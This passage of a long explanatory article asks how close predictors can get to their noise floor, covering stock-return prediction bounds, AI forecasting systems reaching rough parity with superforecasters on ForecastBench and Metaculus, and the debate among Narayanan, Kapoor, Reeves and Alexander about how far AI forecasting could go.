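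Kelly describes much larger models that turn 130 characteristics of US companies into thousands of factors, each the return on a different portfolio. He reports that these models outperformed standard ones with only a few factors. His group also built a version with a transformer and found that simulated performance rose with model size for bonds, commodities and currencies.

These results are encouraging for larger models, but they mostly compare trading performance across model designs or numbers of features. Unlike scaling laws for text, they do not show how prediction error falls with compute and data.

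### How much scarce data could hide

As with life outcomes, a low R² alone does not show whether returns are nearly random or the model had too little data. Chen and colleagues propose a way to tell how much of the shortfall comes from having too little data to learn from. It applies to any method whose forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs.

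Each past outcome contains noise, and the forecast inherits some of it. If the noise has variance σ², the inherited part has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Let L be the average of that sum over all the forecasts. A forecast that simply averages n outcomes gives each a weight of 1/n, so L is 1/n, as in the coin example. In large samples, the expected squared error is at least σ²(1 + L), which gives a lower limit on the R² that a perfect predictor could reach:

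highest possible R² ≥ (measured R² + L)/(1 + L)

The example in Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2026), a set of slides with the same title, is a model with an R² of −5% and an L of 0.25. If the outcome were pure noise, the model's R² should be about −25%. Its actual R² is higher, so it must have learned something, and by the formula, the highest possible R² is at least 16%.

The researchers applied the method to US market returns, using 20,000 random features. They trained on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested on 1990 to 2024. With 95% confidence, the highest possible monthly R² was at least 9% or 19%, depending on the type of feature. Their best model reached 2%. In their slides, Chen and colleagues revise the lower bounds to 6% and 20%, and the best result to 3%.

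If these limits are right, models have yet to learn most of what the inputs can reveal about returns. But Bryzgalova points out that the calculation depends on a small difference between two large numbers. With an L of 2, a measured R² of −170% gives a limit of 10%, but a measured R² of −180% lowers it to 6.7%. Choices about how to prepare the data can easily cause a change of that size. For stock-market volatility, the limit was 17% with one type of feature and zero with the other.

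Some of those choices could also make the limits too low. The researchers capped extreme monthly returns, many of which came during financial crises, when returns have often been more predictable. The method also cannot find a tighter limit with decision-tree models or transformers, whose weights depend on past outcomes.

Some evidence suggests that the method detects real patterns. Across 14 financial variables, the limits from one type of feature correlated at 0.8 with the best R² that Chen and colleagues achieved. For the interest rate on short-term government debt, their best model reached the limit of 10%. The evidence is weaker for market returns, because no model has come close to the limit.

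An R² of 19% would allow an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, compared with 0.37 for holding the market. Campbell and Thompson objected that investors would already have exploited such an opportunity. But investors can't trade on a pattern that is too complicated to learn from the available data, so such a pattern could persist.

The sample-size formula for polygenic scores gives a rough estimate of how much data a model might need to predict returns. Suppose the highest possible R² is 20%, spread over about 1,200 independent features. A model trained on 57 years of monthly returns would then reach an R² of about 2%, and it would need about 500 years of returns to reach 10%. More computing power could not add more months of data. Data on more companies or other markets might help, but if traders learned the pattern that way, their trades would begin to remove it.

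## AI forecasters on questions about world events

Forecasters of world events have few close precedents to learn from, because each election or war happens only once, while a stock market produces thousands of returns every month. But they can read the news before answering, and a language model can also draw on what it learned from text about earlier elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting such events.

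The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute regularly compare AI forecasters with people. The institute's president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose early research found that political experts barely beat random guessing. His later work described superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

### How ForecastBench works

The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from regularly updated records, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of riots. Market questions, such as whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting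 sites.

Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the score of the market price. If the price implied a 60% chance and the event did not happen, the market scored 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% scored 0.25, which is 0.11 better. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

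ForecastBench's superforecaster results use the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters from a single round in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions, so comparing it with them depends entirely on the adjustment.

### From a clear gap to parity

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the most accurate AI model on the main leaderboard, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101. The superforecasters scored 0.081, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending a straight line through the results gave a projected date of November 2026 for matching the superforecasters' score, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

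In July 2026, four months before that central estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A test of whether the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

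Cassi's system works in several stages:

1. It breaks the question into smaller questions and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves articles and keeps those that are relevant and recent.
3. Several language models make forecasts.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

On market questions alone, this system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them.

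*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning scored just over 61. These figures use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster who always gave a 68.9% chance to the outcome that occurred would score 68.9.

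### Bots against professionals

Metaculus's contest, FutureEval, gives people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In early 2026, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, answered 99 questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts. They competed against the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

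For a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. This is 100 times the difference in log loss, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
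| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%.

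*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, from which the interval in the table is derived. The interval is wide enough that either team could really be several points better. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer, at about four times its standard error, although the questions and many of the bots had changed.

Individual professionals still did well. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. In summer, four did.

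Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that one of its simple in-house bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the Spring 2026 Cup. However, many entrants answered few questions, and the bot also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

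Specialised systems placed higher. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the company Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still in progress, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with Preseen, but describes these as exhibition results rather than a strict test against people.

### Objections to the human baseline

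Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams beat individuals. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* argues instead that the comparison was unfair to AI, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is typically more accurate than any one member.

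FutureEval largely avoids these problems because it compares a current team of people with a current team of bots, so its results support the claim of near-parity better than ForecastBench's do. The bots had a small advantage in the spring contest because they forecast during the last 90 minutes of the three days that the professionals had for each question, and so sometimes had newer information.

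The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. The new round should solve the problem of the old baseline, at least for a while. Good Judgment would also like teams to update their forecasts, and people who have decisions to make to choose the questions.

Published market scores from different months are not comparable either. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI. By August the superforecasters' published score had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed, because the index includes the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen. Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the August scale, one point above the superforecasters.

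AI also matches the best human forecasters only on certain kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least as good as the best people on standard questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

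### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard the market price from about ten days before the forecasting deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the price is a sensible way to score well because market prices are usually accurate, but a score obtained this way is weak evidence of a model's own forecasting ability.

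*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 entries with the market price. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

Dominus overstates the result by describing the 442 entries as worse than the price they were given. The test compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the older price exactly would therefore score about 0.0076 worse than the newer price, and with enough questions it would count among the 442. Some of the 527 entries may not have been given a price at all, because ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without one.

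Another of Dominus's comparisons uses the older price. Copying that price would earn about 70.9 points on the market part of the leaderboard, and 204 of the 273 entries there scored no higher. This suggests that about three quarters of entrants did no better than they would have by copying, though the count includes no test of significance.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing a real advantage over the newer price:

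| Forecaster | Improvement in Brier score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 |

Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests. But other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to consider their results separately. The superforecasters had also seen the older price, and only 57 of their market questions had known outcomes.

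A self-published preprint by Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), similarly found that the information frontier language models added to the market price stayed near zero over 25 rounds and did not rise as the models grew. The superforecasters added far more, though in only one round.

The Financial Times tested an AI system on past US interest-rate decisions, and Harford says it did no better or worse than the market. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was only 0.0064 better.

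A good forecaster should use the market price. But a model that only copies the price can never become more accurate than the market, however much compute goes into training it. Its score would stall at the market's level even if the noise floor were far lower.

### Tests on past questions

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test their systems on questions with known answers. As with time series, the training data may contain the answers, and a search result with the wrong date can also reveal them.

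*AI Forecasting in 2026* examines a paper by Phan and colleagues, which reported that an AI system had a slightly better Brier score than a crowd of people on 177 past questions (0.0934 versus 0.0952, where lower is better). The result did not hold up on other questions. The AI's lead also depended on a statistical correction that the researchers applied to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI scored 0.0999.

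The AIA Forecaster, another AI system, scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 markets whose outcomes were still unknown, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the markets'.

ForecastBench and FutureEval collect forecasts before the events happen, so leakage, where a model already knows the answer, cannot explain their results. Telling a model to pretend that it doesn't know the answer does not solve this problem.

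### Where the gains came from

Newer language models account for much of the progress. Metaculus runs a set of bots that use the same prompt with different models, and the best scores rose by about 0.9 points a month. Until mid-2025, simple bots built on the newest models often placed among the top five. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173, because other developers had built more effective methods around similar models.

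These trends, like ForecastBench's, show accuracy by model release date. They are not scaling laws, because newer models differ in training data and methods as well as in compute, and the trends cannot separate these effects. If training compute grew by the same factor every year and nothing else changed, ForecastBench's trend would mean a fixed improvement for each tenfold increase in compute, as in NOAA's temperature forecasts.

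In a live test, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) was 3.6 times as high without search. The forecaster also did better when it could read one set of results before deciding what to look up next. Search lowers the noise floor by giving the forecaster new inputs, whereas the other methods here can reduce only excess loss. The choice of search service seems to matter little. Metaculus compared eleven search setups with the same model in spring 2026, and no service was clearly best.

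**Ensembles.** Among the prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament who answered a survey, 86% combined several forecasts for each question. Combining forecasts partly cancels out their separate errors.

**Recalibration.** A model may be consistently overconfident, for example if events to which it gives a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time. A common correction, Platt scaling, converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then adjusts them with the formula

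new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Developers choose a and b using questions with known outcomes. If a = 0 and b = 0.63, a forecast of 90% becomes 80% and one of 70% becomes 63%. On Metaculus questions from the first half of 2025, this method improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The 0.016 improvement equals a year of progress on ForecastBench's trend, although ForecastBench used different questions.

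**More computation per question.** In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, each pairing a standard version with one set to reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version won in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, it had an average score of 11.3, compared with 4.6 for the standard version. If the settings made no difference and the pairs were independent, the probability of eight wins out of eight would be about 0.4%, but the pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. The survey from the previous autumn found that winners made about 28 model calls per question and other entrants about seven, but winners may have differed in other ways.

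Developers can train models on resolved questions, using the outcomes as feedback much as they use checkable answers in mathematics. The forecasting company Mantic trained an open model this way and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Another specialised model, Foresight-32B, had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions left out of its training, compared with 0.211 for an untuned model with about seven times as many parameters. Most evidence for this method comes from past questions, so leaked answers may have inflated some of the gains.

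The separate gains do not simply add up, because a system that already searches well may benefit less from averaging. But *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates the combined effect of the methods that developers build around a model. In autumn 2025, the top five bots beat a simple bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, used the nine-month figure to estimate that the best AI systems were at about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for top professionals. According to the post, people in the field said the nine-month figure was probably too low by then.

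### Why more bots stop helping

In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, the ten-bot team scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Correlated errors are one reason why extra bots add so little. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and each one's forecasts differ from the true probabilities by errors that average zero and have variance v. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, the average forecast has an expected excess Brier score of

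v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As a share of one forecaster's excess, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | 4 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 82% | 80% |

If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging even an unlimited number of forecasts would remove only a fifth of the excess. High correlations are plausible because language models learn from much of the same text, and forecasting bots often use the same few models and news services. If they all miss the same fact or misread a question in the same way, averaging won't remove the error.

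Correlation alone would make the team's accuracy level off. The larger Metaculus teams actually became less accurate, because they included weaker bots.

Adding a weaker forecaster to an average can still help if its errors differ enough from the others'. Suppose one forecaster has an excess of 1 unit and another has 1.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of their forecasts has an excess of about 0.75, lower than either alone. At a correlation of 0.9, the excess is about 1.18, higher than the better forecaster's. This is why the developer of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring tournament, added xAI's model Grok to its ensemble, and how Mantic chose its experimental four-model ensemble.

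### Parity and the noise floor

AI forecasts could match those of superforecasters and still be far from the noise floor. If both groups have a Brier score of 0.08, the floor could be 0.075, which would leave almost no room for improvement, or 0.03, which would leave a lot. The institute also warns that parity does not mean AI systems have reached the limit of what ForecastBench can measure.

The spring contest between bots and professionals gives some evidence that the two teams had not both reached the error floor set by randomness. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close. The teams therefore often gave noticeably different probabilities. There is only one best probability for any given set of information, so when two forecasters with the same information disagree, at least one of them has some error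 above the floor. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the two teams had read different material.

Human and AI forecasters can also agree and both be wrong. Alexander reports that the best of both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI had solved one by the end of November. A single miss like this is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that both groups could have forecast better.

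## How much better than the best forecasters anyone could be

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on standard questions about world events. How much better they could get depends on how much of the remaining error comes from chance. Nobody has measured that, but several people have argued about it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for teams with simple automated tools. They argued that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to that minimum. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their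 own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor defended the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025, about ten months before the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably reached parity. They do not think of the irreducible error as fixed, since better polls, for example, lower it. They argue that a computer's speed gives it a decisive advantage in chess, but that forecasting needs only fairly simple calculations, so a trained team with simple software can get almost everything out of the available data.

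Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate probability forecasts, so we have no reason to expect people to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit, because people forecast with tools and training, and AI can improve both.

This reply answers the point about evolution but makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use any tool, it can copy the best AI's forecast, so AI could never be ahead. A fair test would have to specify the team's tools in advance.

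The word "meaningfully" is also vague. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to events that happen 80% of the time has an excess Brier score of 0.01 on those events. That is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2025, so who was right could depend on the size of the allowance.

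### Markets against simple models

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) often comes up in this dispute, although it predates modern AI. It measures how much better prediction markets were than crude formulas at predicting more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening-weekend takings of 97 films.

Their model for sport was

chance of a home win = b + (home team's record − visitors' record)/2

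where b is the share of all games that home teams win (58% in football) and a team's record is the share of its recent games that it won. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 8, the model gives the home team a 70.5% chance. The film model used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before it opened.

The table shows the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. In sport, the constant guess allows for home advantage, and for films it is the average takings.

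| Outcome | Constant guess | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, winning margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Film takings, natural logarithm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market's error was 3% lower than the simple model's for football and 6% lower for films. For baseball, their errors were equal to two decimal places. Even a poll of people paid three cents per football prediction, right or wrong, came close to the market.

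Goel and colleagues also tested whether adding information about which teams were playing would improve the football market's predictions. The error stayed at 13.3 points, which rules out a simple bias for or against particular teams, but not a subtler pattern.

The market's advantage looks larger in R² than in the percentages. Compared with the constant guess, the simple football model has an R² of about 0.11 and the market about 0.16, so the market explains nearly 50% more variance. The study compares forecasters only with one another, so it doesn't show how close the market is to the highest possible R². If that limit were 0.17, the market would be almost perfect, and if it were 0.40, the market would leave most of the predictable variance unexplained.

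### Reeves's version

Reeves, who co-wrote the study, applies its lesson to AI in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). He argues that most of the things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A game between two top teams is close to a coin toss, and studying the players closely barely changes the estimated odds. He therefore expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters.

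Reeves disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what this would mean for other skills. They think people are near the limit in many areas, while he thinks forecasting is an exception and that AI will eventually be far better than people at most things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. If AI couldn't beat people at Candy Land, nobody would conclude that it was weak at anything else.

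The weather comparison suits some questions better than others. Forecasters predict tomorrow's weather well, and many questions about world events are at least that easy. For example, two friendly countries will almost certainly not be at war next month. But the result of an election two years away may be very hard to predict.

Reeves adds in a footnote that he is talking about the next couple of years, and that "all bets are off" for a true superintelligence. This weakens the appeal to chance, because if a superintelligence could do much better with the same news, something other than chance must be limiting today's forecasters.

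### Is sport a special case?

In an August 2026 reply to Reeves on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. They do this because few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner.

Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at the 37% of football games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The two markets they studied had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, against 13.5 for the simple model, an advantage of only 2% to 4%. The film market's advantage was only 6%, even though films aren't designed to have unpredictable box-office revenue. Evenly matched contests can explain why so much uncertainty remains in sport, but not why markets added so little to simple models.

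Alexander also cites Metaculus, where professional forecasters' average Brier score is 0.13 better than always answering 50%, compared with only 0.04 better for the sports markets. He concludes that the professionals have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

The comparison shows that Metaculus questions are more predictable than football games, but it is little help in estimating how much forecasters could still improve. Suppose 60% of questions concern rare events with a 3% chance of happening, a chance anyone could estimate from past frequencies, and the other 40% are coin tosses. Someone who knew only those frequencies would beat constant 50% forecasts by 0.13, and no forecaster could do better.

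A more useful test would compare the professionals with a simple model based on past frequencies, as Goel and colleagues did for sport. Alexander himself suspects that, in predicting whether the United States will bomb a country, knowing whether the country is Iran or Canada helps more than the markets' skill does.

He also suggests that a few questions may involve almost no chance. Someone who understood AI and economics perfectly might already know whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, in which case forecasters would have a great deal left to learn. But the answer could also depend on decades of elections, laws and wars, so the noise floor for this question is probably not close to zero.

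### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tried to quantify the ceiling, using a version of Metaculus's scoring scale. Always answering 50% scores about −20, an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters score 30, professionals score 35, and perfect foresight scores 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50.

He made three guesses, each based on a different analogy for how far AI might surpass the best people. He also asked what an AI at each ceiling would say when a prediction market put an event at 50% and the event then happened:

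| AI's final lead would match | Ceiling | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess computers' lead over people | 85 | 62% |

Moving from 50% to 54% sounds like a tiny gain, but it implies that the AI often disagrees strongly with the market. Suppose the AI says 64% for half of these events and 36% for the rest, and both figures are correct. Among the events that happen, 64% had the higher forecast and 36% had the lower one, so the average is

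0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

An average of 54% therefore corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 14 percentage points. For the ceilings of 65 and 85, the typical disagreements are about 17 and 24 points.

The ceilings are very rough. The ceiling of 65 comes from taking Samotsvety's score as 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and adding another 15. But the 50 comes from statistics on Samotsvety's own website, and a reviewer told Alexander that 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. A score of 40 cuts the lead to 5 points, and the same method then gives a ceiling of 45.

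Alexander bases the chess figure on handicaps. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people ahead again. Computers can now give away 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to 3. He treats this as three times the gap between a champion and an average grandmaster, then applies the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. If Samotsvety scores 50, adding three gaps of 15 gives a ceiling of 95. If it scores 40, adding three gaps of 5 gives 55.

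Chess is also a doubtful guide to a noise floor. Nothing in the game is random, so a player can keep improving until every move is the best one available. Computers' lead over people shows how far people were from perfect play, but not how much of a political forecaster's error comes from chance.

Alexander says he got the figure of 56 by converting the root-mean-square errors into Brier scores and then into points, but he does not give the calculation. A simple version gives a lower ceiling. The professionals have a Brier score of about 0.12 and 35 points, and perfect foresight has a Brier score of 0 and 100 points. If the scale is linear between them, each 0.01 reduction in Brier score adds about 5 points. The football market's Brier score was about 0.009 better than the simple model's, which would put the ceiling at about 40. Using the 6% advantage from films instead gives about 43.

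Reaching 56 would take an improvement of about 0.04, roughly the sports markets' whole advantage over always answering 50%. The scale is not perfectly even, but Alexander says most of the distortion is below zero.

He describes his method as napkin maths that relied increasingly on AI, and offers the figures as a starting point for debate. With other reasonable inputs, his three analogies give ceilings from 40 to 95. Reeves would be right that little room remains if the ceiling were near 40, but badly wrong if it were near 95.

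### Running the same events again

A direct way to measure the floor is to repeat the same situation many times and see how much the outcomes vary. Nobody can rerun an election, but researchers have done something similar with music.

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment with more than 14,000 participants, who could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight groups, and these participants could also see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group started with no downloads.

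The same songs did better in some copies of the market than in others. Songs that were popular with people who saw no download counts rarely did badly, and unpopular ones rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th without download counts, but came first in one copy and 40th in another. Success became less predictable when the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the most downloaded songs first.

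The differences between copies show that even a forecaster who knew each song's exact appeal would have been very uncertain about the final ranking at the start. Someone who saw the first few hundred downloads could forecast it better, because early leads tended to attract more downloads. Each copy also had different visitors, so some of the apparent randomness came from differences in taste that a forecaster could in principle have known about.

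Watts, who co-wrote the 2010 study of markets, returned to the question in 2016 with Travis Martin and other colleagues. They tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using a very large amount of data about the posts, the people who wrote them and the success of their earlier posts. Their best models explained less than half of the variance.

To test whether better data could help, they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network. Predictions could be much more accurate when all the posts were equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. Small errors in the forecaster's estimate, or small differences between posts, considerably reduced the best possible accuracy. The researchers concluded that the realistic limit was probably not far above what their models had achieved.

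A simple calculation shows why small errors matter so much. Suppose each person who shares a post causes an average of R other people to share it. If R is below 1, the expected total number of shares is

1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 10 when R = 0.9 and 20 when R = 0.95, so underestimating R by about 5% halves the forecast. Even when R is known exactly, chance makes the total hard to predict. If R = 0.9 and the number of people each sharer influences follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the mean, because most posts spread very little and a few spread very widely.

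Songs and posts are extreme cases, because being popular makes them more popular. Some political events are similar, such as protests that grow because people see others joining. But many forecasting questions are about whether something unusual will happen before a deadline, and the answer is usually no. The Twitter limit also comes partly from a simulation, so it depends on how closely the simulation matches the way real posts spread.

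Strategy games offer a cleaner test. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a game in which players build rival civilisations, to test how well AI handles questions about cause and effect. Researchers can replay a saved game from the same point many times to see the full range of outcomes, or change one thing and see what difference it makes. The replays could also show how far the AI's forecasts are from the best possible ones. The result would apply only to the game, and the real world is harder to forecast.

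### Does slow progress mean a nearby ceiling?

Goel and colleagues saw their results as part of a wider pattern in which sophisticated methods barely beat simple ones, for example in the early M competitions for forecasting business data. But the later M5 competition showed that decades of small gains had been a poor guide to how well anyone could forecast total sales, though a fairly good one for individual products. Slow progress in forecasting hurricane wind speeds was also a poor guide to how much forecasts could improve, since AI then brought clear gains.

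Similar accuracy from different methods is better evidence of a limit if the methods use different information and people have strong incentives to improve on them. Football betting meets both conditions fairly well. Alexander asked Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to repeat the 2010 study with recent sports bets from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Claude Code reported almost the same results, even though far more money is now at stake. Alexander couldn't follow how it reached this answer and doesn't vouch for it. If the answer is right, it supports Reeves's view on sport, at least for the information bettors now have.

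The case is weaker for geopolitics, where AI forecasters were still improving in 2026 and often disagreed with the professionals. Many systems also use market prices, so their scores can be similar without being near the floor.

### What superhuman scores would show

In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a "great test case". Alexander writes that if AI forecasting stops improving at about the level of the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and other skills, but if it goes far beyond that level, people should expect the same in other skills. He thinks the answer will start to become clear within a year and should be decisive within two.

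The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or about to be, which is premature for forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, but a win is little evidence of the size of the lead. The Forecasting Research Institute considers its own results more consistent with AI being equal than ahead.

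How long a decisive test would take depends on the size of the lead. Suppose an AI knows the true probabilities of events that its human rivals all put at 50%. To show an advantage of twice its standard error, it needs about

4/(rivals' excess Brier score)

independent questions. If the true probabilities typically differ from 50% by 24 points, as in Alexander's chess analogy, the excess is about 0.06 and 70 questions are enough. If they differ by only 5 points, the excess is 0.0025 and it takes about 1,600. A large advantage would therefore show up quickly, but a slight one, as Reeves expects, could look like a tie for years.

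A small but well-established AI lead would be compatible with Reeves's view, and perhaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's if it came only from better calibration. A large lead over teams of trained people with the same information and simple tools would contradict all three. Such a lead would not show that the noise floor is low, since AI could be far ahead of people on questions that still depend heavily on chance. If the AI had better information, such as data no human team could read in time, its lead might come partly from a lower floor instead of better use of the same facts.

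If AI stopped improving at about the human level, that would not prove Narayanan and Kapoor right either. Developers might have run out of resolved questions to train on, or their systems might rely too heavily on human forecasts. Researchers could distinguish such a stall from a true ceiling by checking whether forecasters with the same information still disagree and whether new training methods still improve scores.

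## Which features of a task decide whether more compute and data help

A high noise floor does not by itself stop progress. Most of a large language model's loss is probably irreducible, yet its excess loss keeps falling as developers add compute and text. Predictions of height from common DNA variants have almost stopped improving for Europeans, although the inputs explain nearly half the variance. The seven kinds of prediction compare as follows:

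| Prediction | Source of the noise | How researchers estimated the floor | Does excess loss still fall? | What would lower the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
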